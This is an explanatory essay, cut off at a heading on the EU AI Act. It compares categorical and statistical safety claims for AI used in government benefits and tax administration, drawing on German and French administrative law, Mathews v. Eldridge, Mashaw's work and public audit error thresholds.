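# Categorical and statistical safety claims for AI in public administration

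## What a safety claim about government AI says

A safety claim about an AI system is a statement that the system will not fail in some stated way, or will fail that way no more often than a stated rate. Public bodies increasingly have to make such claims, or accept them from suppliers, because AI now does a fair amount of ordinary administrative work. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) covers 2023 and 2024. In it, 35 of 36 member countries reported using AI in at least one area of government. About 64% used generative AI, which writes text or makes images, mostly to help officials search, summarise and draft.

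Safety claims come in two basic forms. A categorical claim is that a stated failure cannot happen, or that the system always meets a stated requirement. A statistical claim is that a failure happens no more often than a given rate, with a given confidence, under given conditions. Officials and lawyers often want categorical claims, but the outputs of the AI models that agencies buy are right only with some probability.

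### The benefits agency

Suppose a benefits agency receives 200,000 applications a year. Applicants upload payslips, bank statements and tenancy agreements. An AI system reads the documents, picks out facts such as income and household size, recommends an award or a refusal, and drafts the decision letter. A caseworker then makes the decision. The software that sends out decisions accepts a refusal only from a caseworker's account, and the AI has no such account. The company that supplies the AI is the provider, and the agency is the deployer.

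Some real tools resemble parts of this. In *PeerCoPilot* (2025), an assistant for behavioural health organisations, the language model GPT-4 extracts a person's age, monthly income and savings. The tool then estimates which benefits the person can get, using formulas that the developers translated by hand from government websites. The developers split the work this way because GPT-4 on its own could give outdated or incorrect answers about eligibility.

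### Five parts of a claim

A complete safety claim has five parts: the failure it covers, the system boundary, the operating conditions, the strength of the claim and the evidence for it. Nobody can check a claim such as "Our AI is safe" without these details.

The failure has to be defined so that two people reading the same letter would agree on whether it occurred. "Misstates the law" is a start, but the agency would still have to decide whether an out-of-date appeal deadline counts, which it should.

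The boundary defines what the claim covers. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for evaluating deployed AI, argues that claims should concern the "configured system", meaning the model with its instructions, tools, permissions, data and safeguards. The same model can be harmless in one configuration and dangerous in another. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adds that the developer should record what is inside the boundary, what counts as environment, what is out of scope, and how the system may change while the claim still holds.

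Operating conditions are the inputs, users, tasks and period for which a claim is meant to hold. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) is about robots, but its list of what the main claim should name also works well for an office: the system and model versions, the tasks, the tools, the operating domain and the system's authority. Versions matter because AI systems have no "final version" to validate against, as the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) warns departments, and a provider may update a model without giving the deployer a say.

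A claim's strength is either "never" or "at most this often, with this confidence". The confidence is necessary because testers see only a sample of cases, and good results can be luck. Words are too vague to replace the numbers. On the likelihood scale in the UK government toolkit, anything below 5% is "rare". The scale is meant for rating risks to a project, but an official who applied it to the agency's letters could describe nearly 10,000 wrong letters a year as rare.

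The last part of a safety claim is the evidence, which covers what somebody inspected or tested, when, and how independent they were of the people who built the system. Srivastava grades independence on four levels, from a team assessing its own system to an outside party with no commercial stake in the result.

People often leave out the last two parts. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies of structured safety arguments, most of them about AI. Many of the claims took the form "no worse than the previous system", with no numerical threshold and no account of how well anyone had checked the previous system. Many also did not state how recent, independent or reproducible the evidence was.

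Here are two claims that the benefits agency might make, with all five parts filled in.

| Part | "The system cannot issue a refusal" | "At most 1 in 1,000 letters misstates the law" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure | A refusal goes out without a caseworker's decision | A drafted letter gives a wrong rule, threshold or deadline |
| System boundary | The AI, its permissions and the software that sends decisions; caseworkers are outside | The AI, its instructions and the legal texts it draws on; caseworkers' edits are outside |
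| Operating conditions | Any application, for as long as the permissions stay as they are | Applications in English, the current model version, this year's rules |
| Strength | Never | At most 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence |
| Evidence | Inspection of the permissions, and attempts to get round them | Lawyers' review of a random sample of drafts |

Both claims can be true of one system, because they concern different failures and rest on different facts. The refusal claim is an architectural guarantee, meaning a categorical claim that rests on how the surrounding system is built rather than on how the model behaves. It would hold even if the agency's AI produced nonsense. Srivastava gives a close parallel in which a company's server rejects any refund over a limit, whatever the model has written. The letter claim depends on what the model writes, so the agency can support it only by reading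 letters and counting mistakes.

The refusal claim is also narrower than it sounds. The AI can still recommend a wrong refusal, and a busy caseworker can approve it. If the boundary includes the caseworkers, the claim is false, because the agency refuses people every day. A minister who told the public that "the system cannot refuse anyone" would be relying on a boundary most listeners don't know about.

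The word "cannot" is also ambiguous. Lee and colleagues separate claims that rest on external controls, such as a missing network connection, from claims that rest on the model's dispositions, such as its training to refuse certain requests. In their sample wording for the second kind, the model refuses "across tested scenarios", which is a report of test results. If the agency's AI had permission to issue refusals and was only instructed not to, "cannot" would be the wrong word, and the agency should instead tell the public how often the AI issued refusals anyway.

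### Rules, predictions, language models and agents

How much this matters depends on the kind of software, and "AI" in government covers many kinds. The OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*, a study of 200 government uses, found long-standing rule-based systems, selective use of machine learning and only limited generative AI. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts these systems into five types. Four are enough here if we count predictive models as one type, whether or not experts can inspect them.

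Rule-based software follows rules that people wrote. It gives the same output whenever the input and the rules are the same. Florida, Texas and California have used it to determine eligibility for public benefits.

Predictive models learn a pattern from past records and use it to score new cases. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, for instance, rates a family's risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. After training, the learned numbers stay fixed, so the same record gets the same score, apart from occasional rounding differences between machines.

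Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a separate procedure called decoding picks one. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) illustrates this with a toy customer-support system that has four options. The model gives about 64% to looking up the order, 20% to escalating the case, 14% to asking a question and 2% to denying the request. If the decoder always picks the most likely option, the system looks up the order. If the decoder picks at random according to the probabilities, which is common, the system denies the request about one time in fifty for the same input.

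Language models usually do not give repeatable output even when they always take the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, describes an experiment in which a model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with random sampling switched off. It produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The outputs differed because the server processes many users' requests together. The number of requests in a group changes the order in which the machine adds numbers, which changes the rounding and can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first.

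The researchers rewrote the calculations so that group size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The change made the model slower. A separate test batch took 42 seconds, compared with 26 on the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) later reported an average slowdown of about 34% for similar repeatability. A language model can therefore produce identical output from the same input if the deployer or its provider controls the servers and accepts the slowdown. An agency that rents a model over the internet often lacks that control, and Hydari and Iqbal note that commercial services that offer a repeatability setting may describe it as best-effort.

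Agents are language models that can look things up, call other software and use the results to choose a next step. Estonia is rebuilding its government chatbot, Bürokratt, as an agent that can query public databases on a citizen's behalf. Even if the underlying model is perfectly repeatable, an agent may act differently from one day to the next because a database entry has changed. To replay a run exactly, an agency would have to record everything the agent received and feed it back.

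The benefits agency's AI is a language model in a fixed workflow, with rule-based software around it that controls who may send a decision.

### Repeatable does not mean correct

Exact repetition lets an official rerun a disputed case and get the same result, and it lets a tester reproduce a fault, but it is not evidence that the result was right. The American eligibility systems that Rystrøm and colleagues describe were fully rule-based, and their failures typically came from programmers miscoding the rules or distorting the policy behind them. Even a rule coded exactly as intended can be unfair. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that denies a benefit to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment, which may exclude women on maternity leave.

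A repeatable mistake can in fact be the worse kind. If the benefits agency's rules contain the wrong income threshold, every applicant between the right threshold and the wrong one gets the wrong answer. This is a correlated failure, one fault that produces the same error in many cases at once. (It is at least easy to trace and correct once somebody notices.)

Repetition also covers only identical inputs. Two applicants with the same income and household rarely send the same documents. One may upload a clean payslip and the other a blurred photograph. A model that treats each file the same way every time may still treat the two applicants differently.

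### The caseload and the single case

An error rate describes a whole caseload. If 1 in 1,000 of the benefits agency's letters misstates the law, about 200 applicants a year get a wrong letter, but the rate does not show who they are or whether the errors are spread evenly. Suppose that 2,000 of the applicants are self-employed and that all 200 wrong letters go to them. The overall rate is still 1 in 1,000, but the rate for self-employed applicants is 1 in 10. The overall rate also does not show how severe the errors are. Srivastava points out that an average loss can be small while a severe outcome remains possible. A wrong deadline that causes a family to lose its home counts as one letter, the same as a wrong deadline that nobody relied on.

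Rystrøm and colleagues note that administrative law in most democracies requires an authority to give reasons for each consequential decision to the person it affects. If an applicant asks why she was refused, telling her that 99.9% of the agency's letters are accurate doesn't answer her question. She needs the facts and the rule that the agency applied to her, in a form she can dispute. Some laws go further and restrict fully automated decisions, which are official decisions about a person made without human involvement.

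Likewise, a caseworker who handles one application perfectly has shown nothing about the other 199,999. An agency that corrects errors when someone complains may never learn how many went unreported. Managers need the error rate and applicants need the reasons for the decisions they receive, and one cannot replace the other.

### Who certifies, who audits and who hears complaints

Certification is a formal finding that a system meets stated requirements. Depending on the rules, the maker or an independent body issues it, usually before the system goes into use. The version in the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, is called conformity assessment. Some governments also require the deployer to assess the risks first. Canada's federal departments must complete and publish an impact assessment before they use an automated decision system. At the end of 2024, only 14 of 36 countries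 required a risk assessment before deployment, according to the OECD.

An agency's internal auditors and the national audit office can examine how a system has performed, but only 11 of the 36 countries audited AI systems after deployment. There are also specialist supervisors, such as Spain's AESIA, which oversees the use of AI by public bodies and companies. Thirty of the 36 countries had an oversight or advisory body for AI, but these bodies mostly issued guidance and seldom audited or enforced anything.

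Complaints normally follow the routes that existed before AI. An applicant asks the agency to reconsider the decision, then appeals to a tribunal or court, or complains to an ombudsman about the agency's conduct. Only 8 of the 36 countries reported feedback or complaint mechanisms for citizens as part of their arrangements for government AI.

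## The legal case for categorical requirements

### A lawful decision for each person

The case for categorical requirements starts from the fact that an overall accuracy figure cannot establish whether a particular applicant was lawfully refused. If she met every condition for an award, the refusal was unlawful, and the figure would be irrelevant to a tribunal hearing her appeal.

An official has only the power over a person that the law grants. Someone who meets the conditions for a benefit has a right to it, and the agency cannot make up for refusing her by treating other people well. She also cannot get the benefit from a competing government.

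Under German lawyers' basic concept of an official decision, the administrative act, a decision cannot be 99.9% lawful. Ludwigs and Velling (2023), in *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht*, quote the jurist Otto Mayer, who in 1895 defined the administrative act as an official pronouncement that settles, in the individual case, what is lawful for the person concerned.

The argument also covers how the agency decides. If a system guesses correctly, the applicant gets the right result, but nobody has applied the law to her facts, and nobody able to notice something unusual has looked at her file. This is a reason to restrict the method even when the results are mostly good.

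### Germany's section 35a

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since January 2017, allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits this and there is neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation. Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz* reproduces the provision.

The permission can come from a statute, a regulation or a local bylaw, but an agency cannot grant it to itself through internal instructions. Similarly, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing but lets national law make exceptions. Ludwigs and Velling add a practical reason for leaving the choice to lawmakers. Rewriting the program after the law changes can take a long time, and lawmakers should decide where to accept that delay.

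Discretion means the law leaves the official a choice about what to do, such as whether to let a family in hardship keep an overpayment. A margin of appreciation means the official has the last word on whether a vague condition holds, such as whether a candidate is suited to a post, and courts review that judgment only within limits. The German parliament's finance committee excluded both because it thought they required an exercise of human will. Ludwigs and Velling also see behind this the idea that automated systems cannot, at least so far, do justice to the individual case.

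Some lawyers had doubted since the 1950s that a machine's output could be an official decision, since no human had willed it. The usual answer, which Ludwigs and Velling accept, is that officials exercised their will when they handed the procedure over to the machine. This answer works well for registering a car, where everyone who meets the conditions gets the same result, but much less well for a hardship case, because the officials who set up the machine knew nothing about the family applying.

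The bar only partly matches the limits of what software can do. In *Germany*, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) give the example of a "prevailing public interest". A court can fully review whether such an interest exists, so the official has no margin of appreciation, yet the concept is very hard to program. Some scholars would extend the bar to such cases, but neither Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer nor Ludwigs and Velling find support for that in the provision's history. Ludwigs and Velling would instead narrow the bar, allowing automation where general instructions have already reduced an official's discretion to a single lawful option.

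Section 35a also covers only fully automated decisions, so it would not apply to the benefits agency, where a caseworker decides. The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment complicates this distinction between fully automated and human decisions under the GDPR. The German cabinet relied on the same distinction in July 2026, when it backed using AI to process asylum applications but left the final decision to humans, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Bundeskabinett* (2026) reports.

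Tax and social benefits have their own procedural codes, which themselves permit full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. A German version of the benefits agency would therefore normally fall under the looser social-benefits rule. Lawmakers can also override section 35a in a particular field, within constitutional limits, so Ludwigs and Velling conclude that the bar on discretion is only a warning to lawmakers. Its practical reach is small so far, and the main examples are online car registration and broadcasting fee notices. For the broadcasting fee, Freistaat Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* repeats the bar on discretion.

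### The link to deterministic software

Section 35a refers to "automatic means" without naming a type of software, and it is scholars who link it to deterministic programs. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer write that public authorities currently use mainly deterministic algorithms, which let people trace each step and predict the result, and that these algorithms suit the standardised decisions section 35a is meant for.

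Ludwigs and Velling use the word "deterministic" slightly differently, to mean a program that does not develop further on its own. They contrast it with self-learning algorithms, which improve through training data or a continuous flow of new cases and may arrive at unexpected solutions. In 2023 they wrote that German administration had not yet reached the stage of using such algorithms for administrative decisions.

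The legal argument for categorical requirements depends on officials being able to follow a system's reasoning from the statute, through the applicant's facts, to the result. Repeatable output alone does not make this possible. A language model does not develop on its own once training has ended, and Thinking Machines Lab showed that it can give identical output for identical input with the right server software. It could pass as deterministic in both respects, but an official still could not follow its reasoning.

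The wording of section 35a would not stop a German authority from using such a model for a decision without discretion, if another law permitted full automation. Objections would have to rest on other duties, such as the one in section 24 of the same Act. It requires an authority that uses automation to consider relevant facts from the person concerned that the automatic procedure would miss. For example, if an applicant writes that her payslip includes a one-off payment for a funeral, somebody has to take that into account even if the form has no box for it. A bill in the state parliament of Baden-Württemberg set out the same duty alongside the state's own section 35a.

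### What follows from a breach

Breaking section 35a has milder consequences than its wording might suggest. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that scholars generally treat a fully automated decision without the required legal basis as unlawful but not automatically void. Because they regard section 35a as a procedural rule, the breach may even be irrelevant under section 46 of the Act, which prevents people from having a decision overturned for certain procedural faults that clearly did not affect the result.

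However, the authority cannot repair the breach afterwards. If it wants a human decision instead, it must start new proceedings. The breach is more serious where the law required discretion and the authority automated the decision anyway. The decision is then flawed in substance as well as in procedure, because nobody exercised that discretion, and it may be void.

So a decision can remain in effect despite a clear breach of a categorical rule. This is consistent with the rest of German administrative law, where an unlawful decision normally remains effective until an authority or court sets it aside.

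### Bavaria's regular checks

Bavaria chose a different rule in its Digital Act of 2022 (*BayDiG*). Article 5(2) requires authorities to check fully automatic systems regularly for fitness for purpose, objectivity and economy, and to provide suitable controls and legal protection when they use AI. The article does not bar these systems from making discretionary decisions, and Ludwigs and Velling find no such bar in the official explanation of the bill. The GDPR still restricts what Bavarian authorities can do.

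The two approaches need different evidence. An authority can show that it complies with section 35a by pointing to the law that permits automation and to the absence of discretion, without testing its system's outputs. Under Article 5(2), a Bavarian authority has to check how its system performs. The article sets no maximum error rate or interval between checks, so an authority could comply with a weak check, but it is hard to see how anyone could assess objectivity without counting mistakes and comparing groups.

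Bavaria has given up some protection for flexibility. An official in another state can say in advance that no machine will decide a hardship case under the general Act, whereas a Bavarian official relying on Article 5(2) can say only that somebody will check the machine. But section 35a does not require anyone to check whether an authorised program keeps working properly, so a miscoded rule could do a lot of damage.

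Other governments also want more automation. According to Bitkom, the German digital industry association, Germany's federal modernisation agenda includes a legal basis for fully automated administrative acts. A draft law before the Austrian parliament also provides for fully automated decisions.

### Algorithms that revise their own rules

France's best-known limit on algorithmic decisions by public bodies concerns self-learning software. In 2018 a group of senators challenged a law that let public bodies base individual decisions solely on an algorithm. They argued that officials would stop judging individual situations themselves. They considered self-learning algorithms worse still, because an agency might not know which rules had produced a decision, and nobody could publish those rules in advance.

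In *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, upheld the provision but read it narrowly. The algorithm may assess a person's situation only under rules and criteria that the controller (the body responsible for the processing) has defined in advance. The provision also does not allow the administration to apply rules other than the law in force.

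The court then listed three conditions for a decision based solely on an algorithm:

- The decision must state that an algorithm produced it, and the person can ask for the algorithm's main characteristics. If certain protected secrets prevent the agency from disclosing how the algorithm works, the agency cannot rely on it alone.
- The person must be able to appeal within the administration, and whoever handles that appeal may not rely solely on the algorithm. A judge can also require the agency to disclose the algorithm's characteristics.
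- The processing must not involve sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or religion. This would exclude many disability benefits.

The court reasoned that the controller must have command of the algorithm and of how it changes, to be able to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it was applied to them. The court therefore concluded that an agency may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules "without the control and validation" of the controller.

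As worded, this bar probably does not cover a model that is frozen after training, because such a model does not revise anything while it handles cases. Even a retrained model seems acceptable if the agency controls and validates the new version before using it. The court did not ban machine learning, and people who say it did leave out the last few words of the decision.

But a frozen model must still satisfy the rest of the decision, which is harder. Nobody at the agency defined the millions or billions of numbers inside a language model as "rules and criteria". The agency could answer that it defined the criteria in its instructions and that the model only applies them. That is plausible when the model reads an income figure from a payslip and ordinary software compares it with a limit, but much less so when the model itself decides whether someone is entitled to an award. The court drew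 its bar on self-revision from the duty to explain, so a model that never changes but that nobody can explain would raise the same problem.

Freezing the model also may not stop the system from changing. If a provider updates a rented model without telling the agency, the agency no longer controls how the model changes, even though the algorithm did not revise itself. An agent that saves notes on past cases and consults them later comes even closer to revising its own rules, although its model stays the same. The court did not address either situation.

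### The duty to give reasons

The French requirement to explain is part of a wider set of duties. Lanna (2026), in *France*, lists four for public bodies that use algorithms: to publish general information, to mention the algorithm in the decision, to give the person affected details on request, and to disclose the source code. In rule-based software, a programmer can read a rule such as an income threshold in the source code. Source code reveals much less about a trained model, because the model's output depends mostly on its learned weights rather than on the code.

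German law also requires authorities to give reasons for their decisions, a duty Ludwigs and Velling trace to the constitution. But an exception dating from 1976 lets authorities omit reasons for decisions made with automatic equipment when the circumstances do not call for them. Lawmakers relaxed procedural rules for such decisions mainly because early computers had so little storage. Storage is no longer so limited, and Ludwigs and Velling think the exception is now redundant because other exceptions cover the same cases.

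A duty to give reasons is categorical because it applies to every decision within its scope. It doesn't require the reasons to be good. An applicant whose refusal letter clearly explains a misreading of the law has what she needs to appeal, but an applicant correctly refused without explanation can't tell whether the decision was right.

Language models complicate this because they can write fluent reasons for almost any result. The letter may cite a rule that supports the refusal even though something else in the file led the model to recommend it. If the caseworker has checked the facts and adopted the reasons as her own, the applicant can at least dispute a person's actual grounds. But if she only clicked "approve", the applicant has no way of knowing what the decision rested on.

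### Judging one person by the numbers

A related philosophical argument does not depend on any country's law. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson discusses a cab that causes an accident in a town where one company runs six of every ten cabs. The company is probably responsible, but most people think a court should not hold it liable on that basis alone. Thomson argues that the court would also need evidence causally connected to this particular accident, such as testimony from a witness who saw the colour of the cab.

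David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offer a different explanation in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). They call evidence sensitive if we would probably not have reached our conclusion had that conclusion been false. The town's mix of cabs would be the same whoever caused the accident, whereas a decent witness would probably have reported a different colour if the cab had been a different colour. Sensitivity also matters in practice, they argue, because if courts rely on insensitive evidence, a person's conduct barely affects whether she is held liable, which weakens her incentive to obey the law.

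Suppose a hundred tenants in one building apply to the benefits agency and declare no wages. Reliable records show that 90 of them worked for a local employer last month, but the names are missing. The agency could refuse all 100, or it could check each tenant's bank statements with a method that is right 90% of the time for both workers and non-workers.

| | Refuse everyone | Check bank statements |
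| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers wrongly awarded the benefit | 0 | 9 |
| Non-workers wrongly refused | 10 | 1 |
| Total errors | 10 | 10 |
| A non-worker's chance of a wrong refusal | 100% | 10% |

Both methods have an overall error rate of 10%, but nothing about an honest tenant's conduct could have cleared her under the first, while her bank statement probably would have under the second.

The main reply is that all evidence is ultimately statistical, as Frederick Schauer argues in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). We trust witnesses because they are usually right, and the agency trusts the bank check because of its 90% record. If we reject good statistical evidence in favour of weaker individual evidence, we may make more mistakes.

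I find this reply only partly convincing.

The last row of the table shows the difference between the two methods, and that row is an error rate. The example is therefore a reason not to rely on an average over the whole caseload, but it is not a reason to reject error rates altogether. An agency could address much of the philosophers' point by reporting how often it refuses people who are entitled.

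Part of the objection still holds. Suppose the records showed that 999 of 1,000 tenants had worked. Refusing everyone would produce one error, compared with about 100 for the bank check, but the one honest tenant could still fairly complain that the agency had refused her because of her neighbours. Whether that complaint justifies about 100 wrong awards is a moral question that better measurement won't settle.

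This objection does not apply to most of what the benefits agency's AI does, because the AI reads the applicant's own documents. The objection would apply if the AI could not read a blurred payslip and filled in the usual wage for the applicant's job. A caseworker who saw only that figure would not know that it was based on other people's wages.

### Whether any rule demands freedom from error

The rules in this section make categorical demands, but an agency can meet each of them and still decide a case wrongly.

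| Rule | What the agency must always do | A wrong decision that would not break the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Section 35a | Keep full automation to permitted cases without discretion | An authorised program rejects a valid car registration because of a coding error |
| French bar on self-revision | Control and validate changes to an algorithm that decides alone | A validated algorithm misclassifies an unusual household |
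| Duty to give reasons | State the grounds for the decision | A letter clearly explains a misreading of the law |
| Right to correction | Reconsider a decision when the person appeals | An applicant with a good case never appeals |

The principle of legality, which requires every decision to be lawful, comes closest to a demand for no error. But it is a standard for judging each decision, and it does not require the agency to guarantee in advance that all its decisions will be lawful. Human caseworkers have always worked under the same principle without being asked to certify that they will never make a mistake.

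Lawmakers and courts expect algorithms to make mistakes. The Conseil constitutionnel ruled that an algorithm can be used alone only if its decisions can be appealed, a condition that would make little sense if the Conseil expected the algorithm to be infallible. Schleswig-Holstein's law goes further. According to *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), a presentation from the German e-government network NEGZ, it requires a human to take over when a system's results defeat their purpose, even if the system is formally working as it should.

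The categorical position is therefore right that an agency cannot answer an individual's complaint with an average, but the average still matters. If the state owes each of 200,000 applicants a lawful decision, a system that makes 400 unlawful decisions breaks that obligation twice as often as one that makes 200. Anyone who takes the obligation seriously has a strong reason to want the errors counted, particularly since many of the people affected will never appeal.

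## The legal and audit case for stated error rates

Courts and public auditors have worked with known error rates for decades, and supporters of statistical claims want agencies to treat AI the same way. Every agency gets some cases wrong, with or without AI, so these supporters argue that an honest certificate should state how many.

### The risk of error in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

The best-known American authority for this view is a case about Social Security disability benefits. George Eldridge received them until officials concluded from written evidence that he was no longer disabled. He could get a hearing only after the payments stopped, and people in his position typically waited more than a year for the result. Eldridge argued that the constitutional guarantee of due process entitled him to a hearing first.

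The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) rejected that argument and told courts to weigh three factors when judging whether a procedure is good enough:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure wrongly deprives someone of that interest, and how much extra safeguards would probably help
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguards

In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, six years earlier, the Court had required a hearing before welfare payments stop. But disability benefits did not depend on need, so the Court thought losing them for a time would usually hurt less than losing welfare. It also expected hearings to add little accuracy, because most disability cases depended on doctors' written reports. And it noted that benefit budgets are limited, so protecting people who are probably ineligible may leave less money for those who deserve benefits.

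The Court's most useful remark for the case for statistical claims is that the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions" shapes the rules of procedure. A procedure can therefore be constitutional even when it is known to produce some wrong results.

This test is hard to apply well without numbers. Suppose the benefits agency refuses 40,000 applications a year and 2% of those refusals, or 800, are wrong. Having a second caseworker review every refusal would catch half of the mistakes, at $20 a file. The review would cost $800,000 and correct 400 refusals, or $2,000 for each one. People can disagree about whether that is worth paying, but they need an estimate of the error rate to have that argument.

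The Court was wary of the numbers it had, though. Eldridge's supporters pointed to a reversal rate of 58.6% among the reconsideration decisions that people appealed. As a share of all denials, the rate was 12.2%, or 3.3% without the reversals at the first stage of review, which took a median of two months. The Court also noted that people could submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not prove that the first decision had been wrong on the evidence then available. But the figures also left out anyone who was wrongly cut off and never appealed.

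The Court called such statistics relevant but not controlling. *Mathews* makes the risk of error a legal question, but it does not set an acceptable error rate. The result might be different for the benefits agency, because its awards depend on income and ending one looks more like ending the welfare payments in *Goldberg*.

### Mashaw on managing a caseload

Jerry Mashaw, a Yale law professor, criticised the ruling the same year for leaving out values such as dignity and equality, which are hard to include in a cost-benefit calculation. But he also made the fullest argument for managing accuracy across a caseload, first in *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974) and then in *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), a book about the disability programme that had stopped Eldridge's benefits.

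Hearings and courts review only the cases people bring to them, and nobody appeals a mistaken award. A successful appeal corrects one decision but may not change how other caseworkers read the same rule. If an agency wants most of its decisions to be right, it has to look for errors itself. It can draw a sample of finished cases, have reviewers decide them again, trace disagreements to a cause such as an unclear instruction, and fix that cause. The agency should keep funding these reviews as long as they cost less than the errors they prevent.

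Mashaw called this model of justice "bureaucratic rationality". In Halliday and Scott's summary, in *A Cultural Analysis of Administrative Justice*, lawmakers decide who deserves help, and the agency's job is to carry out that choice accurately, consistently and cheaply. Mashaw also described two rival models. In one, a professional such as a doctor uses judgment to meet the client's needs, and in the other, the claimant gets a full and equal chance to argue for a right. He found all three attractive but thought each tends to push out the others.

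Some of the people who heard the appeals were furious. In a review of Mashaw's *Bureaucratic Justice*, Greenberg (1984), a Social Security administrative law judge, called the book "a paean to the unleashed bureaucracy" and a retreat from due process. He argued that the programme needed published precedents and proper adversarial hearings, and that giving managers more discretion would make things worse. He also disputed that appeals barely mattered, since judges were by then receiving about 320,000 hearing requests.

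But Greenberg's own figures support Mashaw. Individual judges reversed anywhere from 10% to 90% of the denials they reviewed. Some of that spread may reflect differences in their cases, but it is far too wide to assume that a hearing produces the right answer. Greenberg agreed that this was a serious problem but disagreed with Mashaw about how to fix it.

Mashaw's method is easier to use on software than on people, because an agency can run a model on thousands of old files before it handles a live one, which it cannot do with a new caseworker. In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) makes the related argument that structured quality control can partly replace the adversarial safeguards that automation weakens.

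### Reasonable assurance and materiality

Financial auditors have had to state in writing how much error they can accept. Under International Standard on Auditing 200, they aim for reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of assurance that the accounts are free of material error. They can't offer absolute assurance because they test samples, accounts contain estimates, and people who commit fraud try to hide it.

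Materiality is the size above which an error matters enough to change the auditor's conclusion. Under International Standard on Auditing 320, an error is material if, alone or together with others, it could reasonably be expected to influence decisions that people make using the accounts. The auditor sets a materiality amount at the planning stage, and then a lower working amount, because small undetected errors can add up to a large one.

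Public auditors usually also check regularity, which means whether spending followed the law. A benefit paid to someone who is not entitled to it is irregular even if the agency recorded it correctly. Every payment must be lawful, and the auditor reports whether the unlawful ones add up to a material amount. So public finance already combines a categorical duty with statistical assurance about how well the agency meets it.

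### What public auditors report

| | Threshold | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US federal agencies | Improper payments are "significant" above $10 million and 1.5% of a programme's spending, or above $100 million at any percentage. A programme fails at 10% or more | About $162 billion across 68 programmes in fiscal 2024 |
| European Court of Auditors | 2% of spending | 3.6% for 2024 |
| UK Comptroller and Auditor General | Set by the auditor for each audit | 3.3% of benefit spending overpaid and 0.4% underpaid in 2024–25 |

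The American thresholds come from the Payment Integrity Information Act of 2019. The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU budget, gave 2024 spending an adverse opinion, its most severe kind, because it found error both material and widespread. The UK auditor has qualified the accounts of the Department for Work and Pensions every year since 1988–89 because of fraud and error in benefits other than the State Pension. A qualified opinion means the accounts are sound except for a stated problem.

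None of these percentages applies directly to an AI system. They include fraud and mistakes by claimants, and in the UK fraud accounts for most of the overpayment. They also measure money, not the number of people affected. If the benefits agency paid out €1 billion a year, an error rate of 2% would be €20 million, which could be €200 each for 100,000 families or €10,000 each for 2,000 families.

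The consequences of missing a threshold are also fairly mild. An American agency that fails has to explain to Congress how it will respond. The Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, had an improper payment rate of about 27% in fiscal 2024, nearly three times the limit, and the payments continued. Britain's more than 35 years of qualified accounts suggest that a government can come to tolerate a high error rate.

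Still, Congress and Parliament know roughly how large the problem is and whether it is growing, but they often know much less about AI. The Internal Revenue Service runs the tax credit and can estimate its errors. However, it has hundreds of uses for AI and has not yet assessed the risks of some of them, according to *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026).

### German tax assessment

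Germany's tax offices show how an agency can fully automate decisions and still look for mistakes. Section 155(4) of the Tax Code lets them issue, correct and withdraw tax assessments without an official. A case goes to an official if, for example, the taxpayer has filled in the part of the return for unusual circumstances. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer describe the tax offices' powers as rather broad, in contrast to section 35a, although these powers cover only one kind of decision. They consider tax particularly suitable for automation because so much of it is routine.

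The checks are in section 88(5) of the same code. It allows a tax office to use automated risk filters, which pick out returns for an official to examine, if it meets four conditions. Officials must examine the returns that the filter picks out, and they must be able to choose others themselves. The office must also select enough returns at random for a full examination, and it must regularly review whether the filter works.

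The random checks make it possible to estimate an error rate. Suppose a filter passes 90,000 of 100,000 returns, and officials fully examine 1,000 of those 90,000 at random. If 20 of the assessments are wrong, roughly 1,800 of the 90,000 probably are. Officials could not have estimated this from the 10,000 returns that the filter stopped, because it selected them for looking suspicious.

However, the code does not specify how many random checks are enough, and it does not require the office to publish the results. It also forbids publishing details of the filters where this could endanger uniform and lawful taxation, because people could use them to avoid being checked. That is a good reason to keep the filter's criteria secret, but a much weaker one for withholding the overall error rate. A tax office could disclose, for example, that 2% of the assessments its filter did not flag were wrong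 without helping anyone to cheat.

### Articles 9 and 15 of the EU AI Act

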